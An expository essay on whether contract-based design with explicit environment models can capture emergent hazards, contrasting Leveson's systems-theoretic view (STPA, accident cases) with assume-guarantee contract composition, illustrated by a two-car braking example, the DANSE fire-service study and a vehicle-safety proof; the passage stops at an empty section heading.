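# Whether explicit environment and interaction models let contract-based design capture emergent hazards

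## Contracts, environment models and emergent hazards

Contract-based design is a way to engineer large systems from parts that separate teams build. Each part has a contract that states the conditions under which others will use it and the behavior its builders promise under those conditions. Engineers check each part against its own contract and then check that the contracts fit together, so nobody has to analyze the whole system in full detail at once. The approach is intended mainly for carmakers, aircraft manufacturers and others who assemble subsystems from many suppliers. More recently, researchers have also written contracts for machine-learned controllers and AI agents.

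Contract-based design came from programming. Floyd-Hoare logic, an early method for proving programs correct, describes each command by the conditions that must hold before it runs and those that will hold afterwards. Bertrand Meyer popularized a related technique under the name Design by Contract. Work on contracts for physical machinery grew quickly only in the 2000s. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) gives the industrial motive: a recurrent cause of failure between manufacturers and suppliers is that nobody fully wrote down how and where a part would operate, including possible interference through a shared resource.

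Safety is the disputed application of contract-based design. A system can hurt people even when every part meets its specification, because of how the parts interact. Engineers disagree about whether contracts can catch such cases, and much of the disagreement is about what a contract may describe besides the part itself.

### Components and contracts

A component is any part of a system that an analyst describes by its possible behaviors. A behavior here is a complete record of how the relevant quantities, such as a car's speed, position and brake pressure, change over time. The definition is not limited to hardware and software, so a driver and the car ahead are components just as a braking unit is.

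An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G). The assumption A is the set of behaviors in which the component's surroundings act as its designers expect. The guarantee G is the set of behaviors that count as acceptable. If M is the set of everything the component can do, then M satisfies the contract when

M ∩ A ⊆ G.

A component implements the contract if each of its possible behaviors lies in G whenever the surroundings meet the assumption. *Pacti* (2023) puts the same condition in terms of environments, requiring the component to deliver the guarantee in every environment that meets the assumption. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) set out an early version of the model in *Un modele générique de contrat*, for a European research project called SPEEDS, and *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) still uses the condition, written as A ⇒ G.

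A contract constrains a component only when its assumption A holds, so a braking unit with a contract for dry roads may do anything on ice and still satisfy it. Any run that violates A therefore counts as a success, however badly it ends. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems that contain learned parts, uses this rule to estimate the probability that a system satisfies its contract, passing each simulated run on which A ⇒ G holds. The rule is correct for assigning responsibility, because the component did nothing wrong, but it means that people can be hurt in a run that satisfies the contract.

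Contract theorists do check that A can be satisfied. Benveniste and colleagues call a contract compatible if it has at least one legal environment, which rules out contradictory assumptions. Determining whether the actual street is one of those environments requires information beyond the contract.

### Environment models and the closed loop

An environment model is an explicit description of how everything outside the designed system may behave. *Sciduction* (2012) lists it as one of the three inputs to formal verification, alongside a model of the system and the property to prove. The verification tool then reports whether the system has the property in that environment. If the environment model is wrong, the tool can report that the property holds and miss a bug.

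For a control system, the environment model also closes the control loop, as *Trustworthy AI* (2020) describes it. In a closed loop, the controller's commands change its surroundings, its sensors pick up the change, and the controller responds to the new readings. If engineers test a cruise control against a recording of road speeds, the loop is open because the throttle commands cannot alter the speeds the controller reads. Some faults, such as repeated overcorrection, only show up when the loop is closed.

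How hard it is to write an environment model depends on the system. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that the classic successes of formal verification, such as device drivers, had a well-defined interface between system and environment. Engineers could use an over-approximate model, which allows all the behaviors that can really occur and some that can't. A proof that covers every behavior in the model then also covers the real ones. The paper argues that for a machine that moves among people, over-approximation is likely to produce too many spurious bug reports to be useful, and that it may be impossible even to list all the variables the model should contain.

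### Requirements are claims about the world

Requirements engineering, the study of what a system is supposed to achieve, arrived at a similar structure from another direction. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked it out in the 1990s, and Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives it as a formula:

E, S ⊢ R.

R is the requirement, a condition the customer wants to be true in the world. S is the specification, which covers only what the machine does at its interface with the world. E is domain knowledge, which consists of facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. The symbol ⊢ means that R must be deducible from E and S alone. When E, S and R are treated as sets of behaviors, this is the contract condition with E in place of A, S in place of M and R in place of G.

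Jackson's example is a lift. The customer wants the car to arrive at the floor, but the control software can only switch a motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. A few physical facts connect these actions to what the customer wants. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and a rising car travels a further 8 inches after the motor stops. So the software switches the motor on, waits for the sensor, switches the motor off, and the car halts a quarter of an inch below the floor.

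Now suppose that wear lets the car coast for 10 inches. The same software still meets its specification exactly, but it leaves the car 1.75 inches too high because one premise of the valid deduction is now false.

Every requirement about the world rests on premises of this kind, which is why Zave calls the environment "the only thing" where requirements are concerned. Jackson adds that the premises have to describe the environment as it will be after the new machine arrives, and that the machine may change it. He says such changes in traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict. If drivers learn that the car behind them brakes automatically and start cutting in more closely, a premise about how drivers cut in may no longer hold a year after the proof.

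The terms in the formula also need a reliable connection to physical facts. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. According to Jackson, the indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. If "valve shut" in a proof meant what the panel indicated, the proof's conclusions would have held for the physical valve only by luck.

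Recent work applies the formula to AI largely unchanged. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses it for machine-learning systems and warns that domain assumptions may be incomplete or drift over time, so a requirement can fail while the specification still looks correct. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), on AI agents that act for a user, gives the example of an agent that records a payment as within budget, although the record does not establish that the service charged no extra fees. The paper follows Brian Cantwell Smith's 1985 argument that a proof connects a system to a model but can never connect the model to the world.

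### Two cars

Two cars travel one behind the other at 15 m/s (54 km/h). Each can brake at 7.5 m/s². The following car's driver or software needs 1 second to react when the lead car brakes.

The contract for the lead car's brakes guarantees that the car stops within 15 m, assuming a dry, level road and a speed of at most 15 m/s. The brakes meet it because they slow the car at 7.5 m/s², so from 15 m/s it stops in 2 seconds and covers 15²/(2 × 7.5) = 15 m. The follower's brakes are identical and meet the same contract, with distance measured from the moment they engage.

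Suppose the gap between the cars is 10 m when the lead car starts an emergency stop. For the first second only the lead car brakes. It loses 7.5 m/s, and the gap shrinks by 3.75 m to 6.25 m. Both cars then brake equally hard, so their speeds still differ by 7.5 m/s and the remaining gap closes in another 0.83 seconds. The cars collide after 1.83 seconds at a closing speed of 7.5 m/s. At that moment the lead car has covered 14.9 m of its permitted 15 m and has nearly stopped, as its contract requires.

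The follower travels 15 m before its brakes engage and another 15 m while braking, for a total of 30 m. The lead car travels 15 m before stopping, so the follower needs a gap of at least 15 m to avoid a collision. If the gap is 14 m, the follower hits the lead car at about 3.9 m/s, after the lead car has stopped.

In safety engineering, the short gap is the hazard and the collision is the loss. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a widely used method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of environmental conditions. A loss is harm to anything the system's stakeholders value. A gap under 15 m at this speed is therefore a hazard for as long as it lasts, even if two cars drive 10 m apart for an hour without touching.

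This hazard is a property of the two cars together. An engineer who studies the lead car alone finds speeds, brake pressures and stopping distances that all meet the contract, but the gap between the cars is not among that car's variables. The follower's brakes look equally good when studied alone. Better components do not remove the problem and may make it worse. If the supplier improves the lead car's brakes to 10 m/s², the car stops in 11.25 m, well within the contract, but the follower now needs a gap of 18.75 m.

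An emergent hazard is one that arises from how components interact and is not visible in any component studied alone. Philosophers also use "emergent" in stronger senses, which come up later. The notion is standard in safety engineering. Leveson and Thomas treat safety as an emergent property and give a minimum distance between vehicles as an example of a constraint that must be enforced on the system. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.2.3 Controlling interactions between components*, guidance from the University of York, warns that unsafe behavior may emerge even when individual components meet their requirements. Its entry on how to demonstrate that a design has dealt with this is marked "To be determined".

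If the analyst adds the follower as a component, with its own speed, reaction time and brakes, and tries to prove that the two cars never touch, the proof fails because the run with the 10 m gap is a counterexample. Adding the second car to the model is enough to reveal a hazard that neither component showed on its own.

To repair the proof, the analyst must add the assumptions that the gap is at least 15 m when braking starts, the follower reacts within 1 second, and its brakes deliver 7.5 m/s². The analyst must also assume that the lead car brakes no harder than 7.5 m/s², which is easy to overlook. The lead car's original contract set only an upper limit on its stopping distance, because a designer considering one car sees no harm in stopping too soon. Modeling both cars together shows that a lower limit is also needed.

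The proof holds under these assumptions, but the result depends heavily on them. If the analyst assumes that the lead car never brakes harder than 3 m/s², as in gentle city driving, a gap of 2.5 m is provably enough. If the lead car may stop dead, as it would on hitting a wall, the follower needs 30 m. If the lead car never slows down, an assumption that takes one line in *ScenicProver*'s notation, any gap is safe. All three proofs are valid, but the gaps they require differ by a factor of twelve or more, and only facts about real drivers can determine which one to use.

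The follower's driver might maintain the assumed gap, or an automatic distance controller might. The analyst can model that controller as another component that guarantees the gap, but its guarantee will have its own assumptions about what its radar detects or how other drivers change lanes. For example, a third car could pull into a 25 m gap held by the controller, leaving 10 m in front of the follower. If the model contains only two cars, this is an unmodeled interaction, which is an influence that the analysis does not represent. The follower is then back in the hazardous state, even though the proof about two cars remains correct.

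### The question and three answers

Adding a component exposed one hazard but made the proof depend on a new assumption. Contracts may be able to capture emergent hazards if engineers keep adding components, with explicit models of the environment and the interactions within it. But the interactions that cause accidents may mostly be ones that nobody modeled.

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, defends the systems-theoretic view that losses increasingly come from interactions among components that all work as designed. On this view, analysis has to start from the whole system and its control structure, the loops of commands and feedback among machines, operators, companies and regulators. On the contract-based view, the environment, other road users and human controllers are components like any other, so once engineers give them contracts, the rules for composing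 contracts extend the proof to their interactions. An intermediate view, close to that of Rushby (2011) in *Composing Safe Systems*, is that emergent hazards are interactions nobody anticipated, and that analysts can reduce this ignorance step by step because finding a hazard means finding a missing assumption.

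## The systems-theoretic view: accidents in which no component failed

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked on software safety for about 40 years, thinks traditional hazard analysis is badly suited to losses like the collision of the two cars. Engineers use it to look for a chain of failures from a first fault to the loss, then try to break the chain by making parts more reliable, adding spares or putting barriers between events. This approach doesn't work for a loss in which nothing failed, because there is no such chain to find or break.

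### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of why accidents happen. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) builds the theory from constraints, control structures and process models.

A safety constraint limits the behavior of the whole system. For example, the power must be off whenever access to a high-voltage source is open. The control structure has to enforce the constraint, and in STAMP, an accident means that this control was inadequate. A broken part can be the reason, but so can an outside disturbance or a bad interaction between working parts.

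The controller's process model represents the current state of what it controls, how the variables relate, and how the state can change. In a person it is a mental model, and in software it may be a few stored variables. If the model is wrong, the controller can issue a command that would be right in the modeled state but is disastrous in the real one. Leveson (2020), in *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?*, calls this the most common cause of accidents that stem from unsafe control. For example, a pilot who doesn't realize that the aircraft has stalled won't act to end the stall.

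A regulator's process model can be wrong too. In Walkerton, Ontario, contaminated drinking water made about 2,400 people ill and killed seven. Dulac and colleagues trace the accident partly to the closure of a government water-testing laboratory. The private laboratories that replaced it were not required to report bacteria to the ministries, and without those reports, officials thought the water was cleaner than it was. An analyst who studied only the pumps and pipes would not have found this gap in reporting.

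STPA, the hazard analysis built on STAMP, has four steps: analysts name the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, list the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out scenarios in which a controller might take them. MIT lists a 2024 evaluation of the method by specialists from several aviation authorities and NASA, and a 2023 analysis of an aircraft controlled by a neural network. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies STPA to systems that combine AI and people.

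### The argument against component proofs

Leveson's 2020 column in *Communications of the ACM* begins by claiming that software cannot be unsafe by itself. It only releases bits, and harm needs a physical process, so nobody can judge whether a program is safe without knowing what it controls. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was safe on that rocket. When engineers reused it on Ariane 5, which flew a different trajectory, the new rocket exploded on its first flight.

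The column then distinguishes reliability from safety. A gun that fires every time is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall, but firing it is safe only in the desert. In contract terms, the gun meets its guarantee in both places.

Leveson therefore argues that showing each component to be safe in isolation does not show that the whole is safe. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) lists the conditions that inference would require. The components would have to operate independently and behave the same alone as they do together, with no feedback loops or nonlinear interactions, and analysts would have to be able to examine the interactions in pairs. An aircraft's weight meets these conditions, since it is the sum of the weights of the parts, but gridlock does not, since no property of a single car predicts a jam. Contract theorists reply that a contract can state how a part depends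 on the others.

Testing the software more thoroughly doesn't help much. One aircraft collision-avoidance system has an estimated 10⁴⁰ states, far too many to test. Even a complete set of tests would only check the software against its requirements, and Leveson thinks the fault nearly always lies in the requirements. In her view, simulation has a related weakness because it covers only the conditions its designers thought of, while accidents come from conditions they overlooked or assumed to be impossible.

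Leveson also argues that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent with each other, such as a model of the program and a model of the requirement. One could add a model of the physical process, but she says that complete discrete models of complex physical systems do not exist.

That is true, but it doesn't establish her conclusion, because an over-approximate model is enough for a proof. In the two-car example, a single number, the lead car's hardest possible braking, replaced the physics of tires, brakes and road. Whether engineers can build such a model without leaving out a behavior that occurs depends on the system.

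### Four accidents

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander during its descent in 1999. No data came back from the descent, so what follows is the investigators' most likely scenario. Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor that signaled contact with the ground. The lander might tip over unless the engines stopped within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, so the software was built to cut them promptly. When the legs unfolded, well above the surface, the sensors gave a brief false signal, as sensors of this type normally do, and the software stored it. About 40 m up, the software began to act on touchdown signals, and the stored signal caused it to shut the engines down.

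Dulac and colleagues say that the legs and the software both performed correctly and that the designers had not accounted for the interaction between them. Whether the software performed correctly depends on which document counts as the specification. It violated the mission's general requirement to guard against a premature touchdown signal, but it met the more detailed requirements that reached the programmers, which did not mention the signal from the unfolding legs.

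The second accident happened in Warsaw in 1993. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft on the runway but can cause a crash in flight, so the Airbus A320's software blocked it until both main landing gears carried weight. A Lufthansa crew landed in rain with a tailwind and, expecting a crosswind, touched down on one main gear first. The other gear took about nine seconds to settle. The software also used wheel spin to detect a landing, but the wheels were slow to spin up on the wet runway. During those seconds the pilots had neither reverse thrust nor the wing panels that help an aircraft brake. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. The lockout worked as its designers intended, and the crew used a normal crosswind technique. The accident resulted from the combination of the two on a wet runway, while the software's process model still represented the aircraft as airborne.

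In another case, Navy aircraft ran a planned test while ferrying missiles. A pilot aimed at the aircraft in front, as instructed, and tried to fire a dummy missile. The weapons software was designed to substitute a different missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software launched a live missile from a better position. The software worked as designed and the pilot followed instructions, but apparently nobody involved in the test knew the software could substitute missiles.

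Leveson uses STAMP to reanalyze the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, on which the Dutch Safety Board published a full report. Operators were restarting the plant after maintenance and warmed the reactors with ethylbenzene, a liquid hydrocarbon, which reacted with the catalyst pellets and produced gas. Meanwhile, the liquid in a separation vessel rose above its maximum level, and an automatic system closed the line to the flare, the stack where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out of it. This also stopped the gas from escaping through that line. Pressure climbed faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

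The protective devices all worked as designed. The operators kept adding heat because they thought the startup was going too slowly. They thought the alarms and pressure swings were normal, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. Both operators and designers believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests.

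The Moerdijk explosion only loosely fits the description "no component failed". The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect hot spots, and the operators did not use the manual trip switches. Leveson attributes such problems to design, instructions and training, but under a stricter specification for the sensors or the operators, they would have counted as failures. The cause of the explosion is the same either way, but the share of accidents classed as "without failure" depends partly on how strict the specifications are.

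### Why these are not "normal accidents"

After Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory that some accidents like these are inevitable. He called a system interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators can't readily see or understand, and tightly coupled if a change in one part quickly spreads to others. Perrow held that systems with both properties will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent, which he called normal accidents. He thought society should not build such a system if one of these accidents could be catastrophic.

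Leveson accepts that complexity and coupling raise the risk but rejects Perrow's conclusion that accidents in such systems are inevitable. Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow was right about the faults of redundancy but considered no other engineering remedy. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke loose, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. Engineers can also use harmless materials, simplify the design or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart so that controllers have time to correct a mistake.

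In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) add that the accident record does not fit Perrow's classification. Perrow placed aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. He ranked mining lower on his chart, though it has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some systems' coupling from how often they had accidents. The many near misses with nuclear weapons weaken that part of the evidence, however, because a reader could take them as a sign of luck, as Leveson and colleagues concede.

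Leveson argues that engineers can design out many hazards by working from the top down. In *Safety-III*, a white paper on healthcare, Leveson (2026) ranks eliminating the hazard first, for example by giving feeding tubes and oxygen tubes connectors that do not fit each other. Making the hazard rarer ranks second, and limiting the damage third. None of this requires a list of every possible cause; a ship's designer, for example, can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink.

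Leveson writes of engineered systems that "it is usually possible to predict the emergent behavior", because people designed them and know the design. This is hard to reconcile with her case against simulation, which rests on "unknown unknowns" that engineers have no way to determine. A constraint avoids part of the difficulty. For example, "The engines stay on until the lander reaches the surface" rules out every early shutdown, whatever causes it. But to enforce the constraint, engineers still have to work out how the software could violate it, and an STPA team can overlook a false sensor signal just as a simulation team can.

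So the case for STPA has to be that analysts who use it overlook less. The best evidence Leveson offers is a 2022 comparison at a fertilizer plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced team had analyzed its carbon dioxide removal system with HAZOP, the process industry's standard method, in which analysts consider what would happen if flows, pressures and other conditions departed from their intended values. The team made 436 recommendations but missed a requirement to shut off a gas supply valve, and the omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire later studied the same system, using only information from before it began operating. With less than half the people and less than half the time, this team anticipated the causes of the incident. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one plant and one known incident, and John Thomas, who co-wrote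 the study, also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

### Would formal verification have prevented any of them?

In her 2020 column, Leveson claims that formal verification would have prevented none of the accidents in her examples, nor any of the hundreds of others she has seen, because none involved "erroneous implementation of correct, complete, and safe requirements". Proving that code meets its requirements does not make a system safe if the requirements are wrong.

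The evidence is her own long and unusually broad experience, which includes work on the reports about the Columbia space shuttle and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. But the column does not list the accidents or give a rule for classifying them, so nobody else can check the count. The count also leaves out accidents that verification prevented, since those are never investigated.

Her wording also makes a counterexample hard to find, because after almost any accident someone can point to something the requirements should have included. Leveson herself investigated the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. One of its faults was a one-byte counter that rolled over to zero on every 256th pass, which made the software skip a safety check. A verification tool can find that kind of error if someone has specified that the check must always run. Her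 claim holds here only if the lack of such a written requirement counts as a requirements problem.

The loss of a military satellite is harder to fit into this view. *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017), a summary of Leveson's own work on spacecraft losses, attributes the failure of the Titan IV rocket carrying it to a misplaced decimal point in a constant for the roll rate filter. The intended value was right, so this looks like an erroneous implementation of a correct requirement, unless configuration data don't count as implementation.

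Even if the count of zero is right, it applies only to verification that proves code meets the requirements engineers were given. Verification with a modeled environment checks whether the software and its surroundings together keep a system-level constraint. In the column, Leveson dismisses this second kind by arguing that complete models do not exist, which is an argument about models in general. The accident count would support that argument only if engineers had tried such verification on those systems and it had missed the hazard, and Leveson does not report that they had.

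A model of the Mars lander would have needed one more fact, that a sensor may give a false signal when its leg unfolds. Engineers already knew this. A tool checking whether the engines stay on until touchdown could then have produced the fatal sequence as a counterexample. A model of the Warsaw landing would have needed to include a wet runway and a landing on one gear, both familiar to pilots. The missile substitution was a deliberate feature, so its designers could have described it to whoever planned the test. In each case someone knew the missing fact, and the difficulty was getting it into the analysis before the accident.

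At Moerdijk, the people who would have built the model wrongly believed that a runaway reaction was impossible. Even without knowing about the reaction, they could have revealed the trapped gas by letting pressure in the model rise for any reason. But if they had written their belief into the model as an assumption, a proof that the reactor could not explode in this way might well have succeeded.

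## The contract-based reply: the environment and the controllers as components

In the Mars lander, Warsaw and missile test cases, somebody knew the fact missing from the analysis. The contract-based reply to Leveson is that an analysis misses an interaction only when one side of it has not been modelled. On this view, engineers should model the pedestrian, the operator and the other cars as well as the machine, and then work out how they behave together.

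The mathematics of contracts already allows the environment to be treated as a component. *A Platform-Based Design Methodology with Contracts and Related Tools* (Nuzzo, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues) defines a legal environment as a component whose behaviors all satisfy the contract's assumption, so the same rules apply to a pedestrian as to a pump. For the lander, the software's contract would have assumed that a leg signals only on touchdown, and an engineer who compared that assumption with a description of the leg would have found the conflict.

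### How contracts combine

Contract theorists first put each contract into a standard form. A run that violates the assumption A already counts as a success, so they add all such runs to the guarantee:

G becomes G ∪ ¬A,

where ¬A is the set of behaviors outside A. This step, called saturation, changes neither the components that satisfy the contract nor its legal environments. For example, suppose an amplifier must double its input, assuming that the input lies between −1 and 1. One amplifier doubles every number, and another gives an output of 2 for any input above 1. Both satisfy the contract, and the saturated guarantee includes the behaviors of both.

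One contract refines another if it can safely take its place. For saturated contracts, (A₂, G₂) refines (A₁, G₁) when

A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁.

A new contract refines an old one if it accepts every environment that the old one accepted and promises at least as much. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) contains a computer-checked proof that this test agrees with the general definition of refinement. A carmaker that has checked its design against the old contract can therefore accept any part built to the new one without repeating the check.

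Composition produces the contract of two components working together:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂).

The first line holds because the pair must deliver both guarantees. The combined assumption can be weaker than A₁ ∩ A₂ because each component is part of the other's environment and may supply some of what the other assumes. Nuzzo and colleagues give the example of a producer that guarantees a positive number and a consumer that assumes one. The formula gives the pair an assumption that is always true, so they work together in any environment.

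The last term of the formula makes compatibility, the existence of at least one legal environment, too easy to achieve. It adds every run in which a component breaks its guarantee, so the combined assumption is almost never empty. But the environment can't make a component break its guarantee. When it is clear which side controls which variables, Nuzzo and colleagues therefore require the assumption to hold for every output the components may produce. If the first component's output y feeds the second, the condition on the outside world becomes

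A₁ ∧ ∀y (G₁ → A₂).

In words, the environment must satisfy the first component's assumption, and every output the first component's guarantee permits must satisfy the second's assumption.

### The required gap as a calculation

In the two-car example, let g be the gap when the lead car starts an emergency stop from 15 m/s, and let s be the distance it then needs to stop. The follower always needs 30 m. In a hard, steady stop the cars avoid a collision exactly when g + s ≥ 30. (Under gentle braking they come closest while both are still moving, and the condition is different.) On a dry, level road the two contracts are:

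- Lead car: guarantee s ≤ 15.
- Follower: assume g + s ≥ 30, guarantee no collision.

The lead car controls s, so the gap g must satisfy g + s ≥ 30 for every s from 0 to 15. The worst case is s = 0, which gives g ≥ 30.

This is twice the 15 m gap found earlier by hand, because the lead car's contract permits it to stop instantly. The required gap falls to 18 m if the supplier promises a stopping distance between 12 m and 15 m, and to 15 m if the supplier promises exactly 15 m. Both of these contracts refine the original, so nobody who relied on the original has to recheck anything.

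The calculation also covers the supplier's improved brakes, which raised the necessary gap to 18.75 m. An engineer who had derived the gap from the contract, instead of measuring the old brakes, would already have required 30 m, so the improvement would have been harmless. However, 30 m is more than the actual brakes need.

Now suppose the analyst adds a component for the follower's driver, who guarantees only that g ≥ 10. The condition g ≥ 30 fails for some of the gaps this driver may leave, and nothing outside the two cars can make it hold, so the contracts are incompatible. The best argument for the contract-based view is that the analyst has found this emergent hazard from the contracts alone, without a list of accident scenarios and before anyone has built either car.

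Guarantees that depend on each other need more care. Suppose two drivers in neighboring lanes each guarantee to stay in lane, assuming that the other does. If both drift across the line at once, neither has broken the contract, because each driver's assumption has failed. The compatibility test rejects this pair because such a run is possible. To prove that both stay in lane, the analyst needs to establish that both begin in lane and that each stays there for the next moment provided that both have done so until now.

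### DANSE: contracts for a city's fire service

Real systems have too many parts for hand calculation. The European project DANSE applied contracts to "systems of systems", whose parts have separate managers and may join, leave or fail during operation. An airport's traffic management is one example. *An Application of SMC to continuous validation of heterogeneous systems* (Arnold, Baleani and colleagues, 2017) describes the method and tests it on a model of a city fire service.

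Engineers write the contracts in GCSL, the project's own language, which combines near-English sentence patterns with expressions about groups of components. One example requires that whenever any temperature sensor in a critical component reads above that component's threshold, a cooling fan connected to it switches on within one to five minutes. The requirement does not name particular sensors or fans, so it still applies when someone adds more. Software translates the requirement into a temporal logic formula and checks the formula against a recorded run.

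The project did not try to examine every possible run. Legay, Quilbeuf and Oquendo, in an overview of DANSE, explain that the number of states is too large and that engineers may not even know how all the parts interact. DANSE used statistical model checking instead. The tool simulates the system many times, checks each run against the contract, and takes the share of successful runs as an estimate of the probability of success. To get within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ, a standard bound requires

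N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For an error of 0.1 and 99% confidence, N is 265. The number is the same for ten components or ten thousand, which is why the method can handle large systems.

The model city had ten districts covering about 23 km². Its components included the districts, fire stations, fire engines, firefighters and headquarters. Fires broke out at random in each district, and headquarters heard of them after a random delay. Each run covered 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours. Arnold and colleagues estimated the probability that the total burning area stayed below a limit for the whole run, and the probability that it did so for at least 90% of the run.

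| Limit on the burning area | Always below the limit | Below the limit at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the city | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 0.001% (about 230 m²) | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 0.0001% (about 23 m²) | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 0.00001% (about 2.3 m²) | 0.35 | 0.996 |

Small fires were therefore common but usually short. The estimates do not always rise with the limit because each comes from a separate set of runs and may be off by 0.1.

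In plots of individual runs, Arnold and colleagues found some in which the firefighters never controlled the fire and it spread over entire districts. They call this an unwanted emergent behavior. They wrote a new contract requiring that no district ever burn completely, and estimated the probability that it holds at 0.9622, or 255 of 265 runs. Given the margin of error, the chance of losing a district in one run is between 0 and 0.14. They suggest that more fire engines might solve the problem.

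This result partly supports the contract-based view. The modelers described fire engines and districts separately, and combining them produced a failure that no single component has. But a person noticed the failure on a plot, and the statistical tool measured how often it occurred only after someone had put it into words. The tool had already detected some effect of the failure, since Arnold and colleagues say that these runs explain why the contracts on total burning area did not always hold. So checking a contract about the loss can reveal the effect of a hazard that nobody has named, if the hazard occurs in the model and the contract covers the damage. The model had no component for the water mains, so no run could have shown a fire spreading because several crews drew on the same main.

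The runs are also likely to miss rare hazards. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing it at all in 265 runs is under 3%. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.001 would take 10,000 times as many runs, and each set of 265 took roughly half an hour. Arnold and colleagues name techniques for rare events as their next step.

The probabilities also depend on assumed inputs. Ten lost districts in 265 runs is about one for every three days of simulated time, which is too high to be a realistic forecast for a city. Arnold and colleagues say they were showing how to include such distributions, not estimating them from observations. DANSE's partners also used the approach on real problems. Legay and colleagues say these included a national water system and an air traffic system that had to be operational more than 99% of the time over 25 years, but they still list the specification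 and verification of emergent behavior as future work.

### A proof for any number of automated vehicles

A proof can cover rare runs that sampling would miss. Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, prove that a whole system of automated vehicles stays free of collisions, however many vehicles it contains. In their earlier work, a central coordinator allotted road space to each vehicle, and they proved that the composed contracts held at the start and after every step. The 2024 version has no coordinator. Each vehicle sees only its surroundings and assumes that the others obey the traffic rules.

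The proof gives each vehicle a free space, a stretch of its route that no other vehicle may use for now. Let B(v) be the distance the vehicle needs to brake to a halt from speed v. If p is its position along the route and π is the end of its free space, it must always satisfy

p + B(v) ≤ π.

The vehicle can then always stop inside its own space. In the two-car example, B(15) is 15 m, so an automated follower at that speed must always have at least 15 m of clear road ahead. The follower treats the lead car's present position as a point where it may have to stop, and begins to slow before the gap falls below 15 m. It therefore needs no assumption about how hard the lead car brakes, only that the lead car does not reverse.

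Junctions need a further rule. Suppose a vehicle wants to join a main road and needs time t to clear the merging point. Another vehicle is approaching on the main road at a distance d, where the speed limit is V. The first vehicle may go only if

V·t + B(V) ≤ d.

With a speed limit of 15 m/s and 4 seconds to clear the merge, the approaching vehicle must be at least 75 m away. If no vehicle is visible, the rule assumes one at the edge of the visible road, driving at the speed limit, so the proof covers some traffic that the merging vehicle can't see.

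Bozga and Sifakis then argue by induction. In a safe state, no two free spaces overlap. During the next time step every vehicle stays within its own space, so none collide, and no vehicle's space gets shorter at the far end. The next state is therefore safe too, and a system that starts safe remains safe. The argument depends on several conditions:

- Maps and visibility: a separate system has already solved perception and supplies a correct map with the position and speed of every obstacle. Merges and junctions are far enough apart that a vehicle faces only one at a time. Speed limits never rise on the approach to a junction. The limit of what a vehicle can see never moves backward along the road, and a vehicle at a junction's entrance can see all of it.
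- Kinematics: the braking distance at every speed is known, and the vehicle achieves it. The controller updates often enough, which means at least every 200 milliseconds in one example.
- Other road users: every vehicle follows the same control rules, keeps to the speed limit, signals lane changes and never reverses. The only obstacles are vehicles and traffic signals, so there are no pedestrians, cyclists or fallen branches.

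Bozga and Sifakis call some of these conditions mild, including the one on visibility. But the visibility condition is quite hard to meet on a city street, because a bus that pulls up beside a junction can hide a side road that was visible a second earlier.

The theorem is still the best available evidence that composition can handle unnamed hazards. The proof specifies only the loss, a collision. Within the model, it rules out every way that twenty vehicles could collide at a series of merges, including ways no engineer has thought of. The fire study could not rule out losses in runs it had not sampled.

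The result is much weaker outside the model. The lane-change rule lets a driver move over only if the car behind has room to stop, so in the proved system the third car can't pull in just ahead of the follower. The proof uses this rule to show that no vehicle suddenly appears too close ahead of another. If a human driver cuts in anyway, that part of the proof fails and the theorem no longer applies to the follower.

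The theorem also does not cover losses other than the named ones. If every vehicle at a junction waits forever, none collide and the theorem still holds. Bozga and Sifakis recognize that overcautious control can cause deadlocks and design their rules to let vehicles proceed, but the theorem does not guarantee that any vehicle reaches its destination. An ambulance stuck behind cars that satisfy the contract would be a hazard that the contract omits.

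### People and organizations as components

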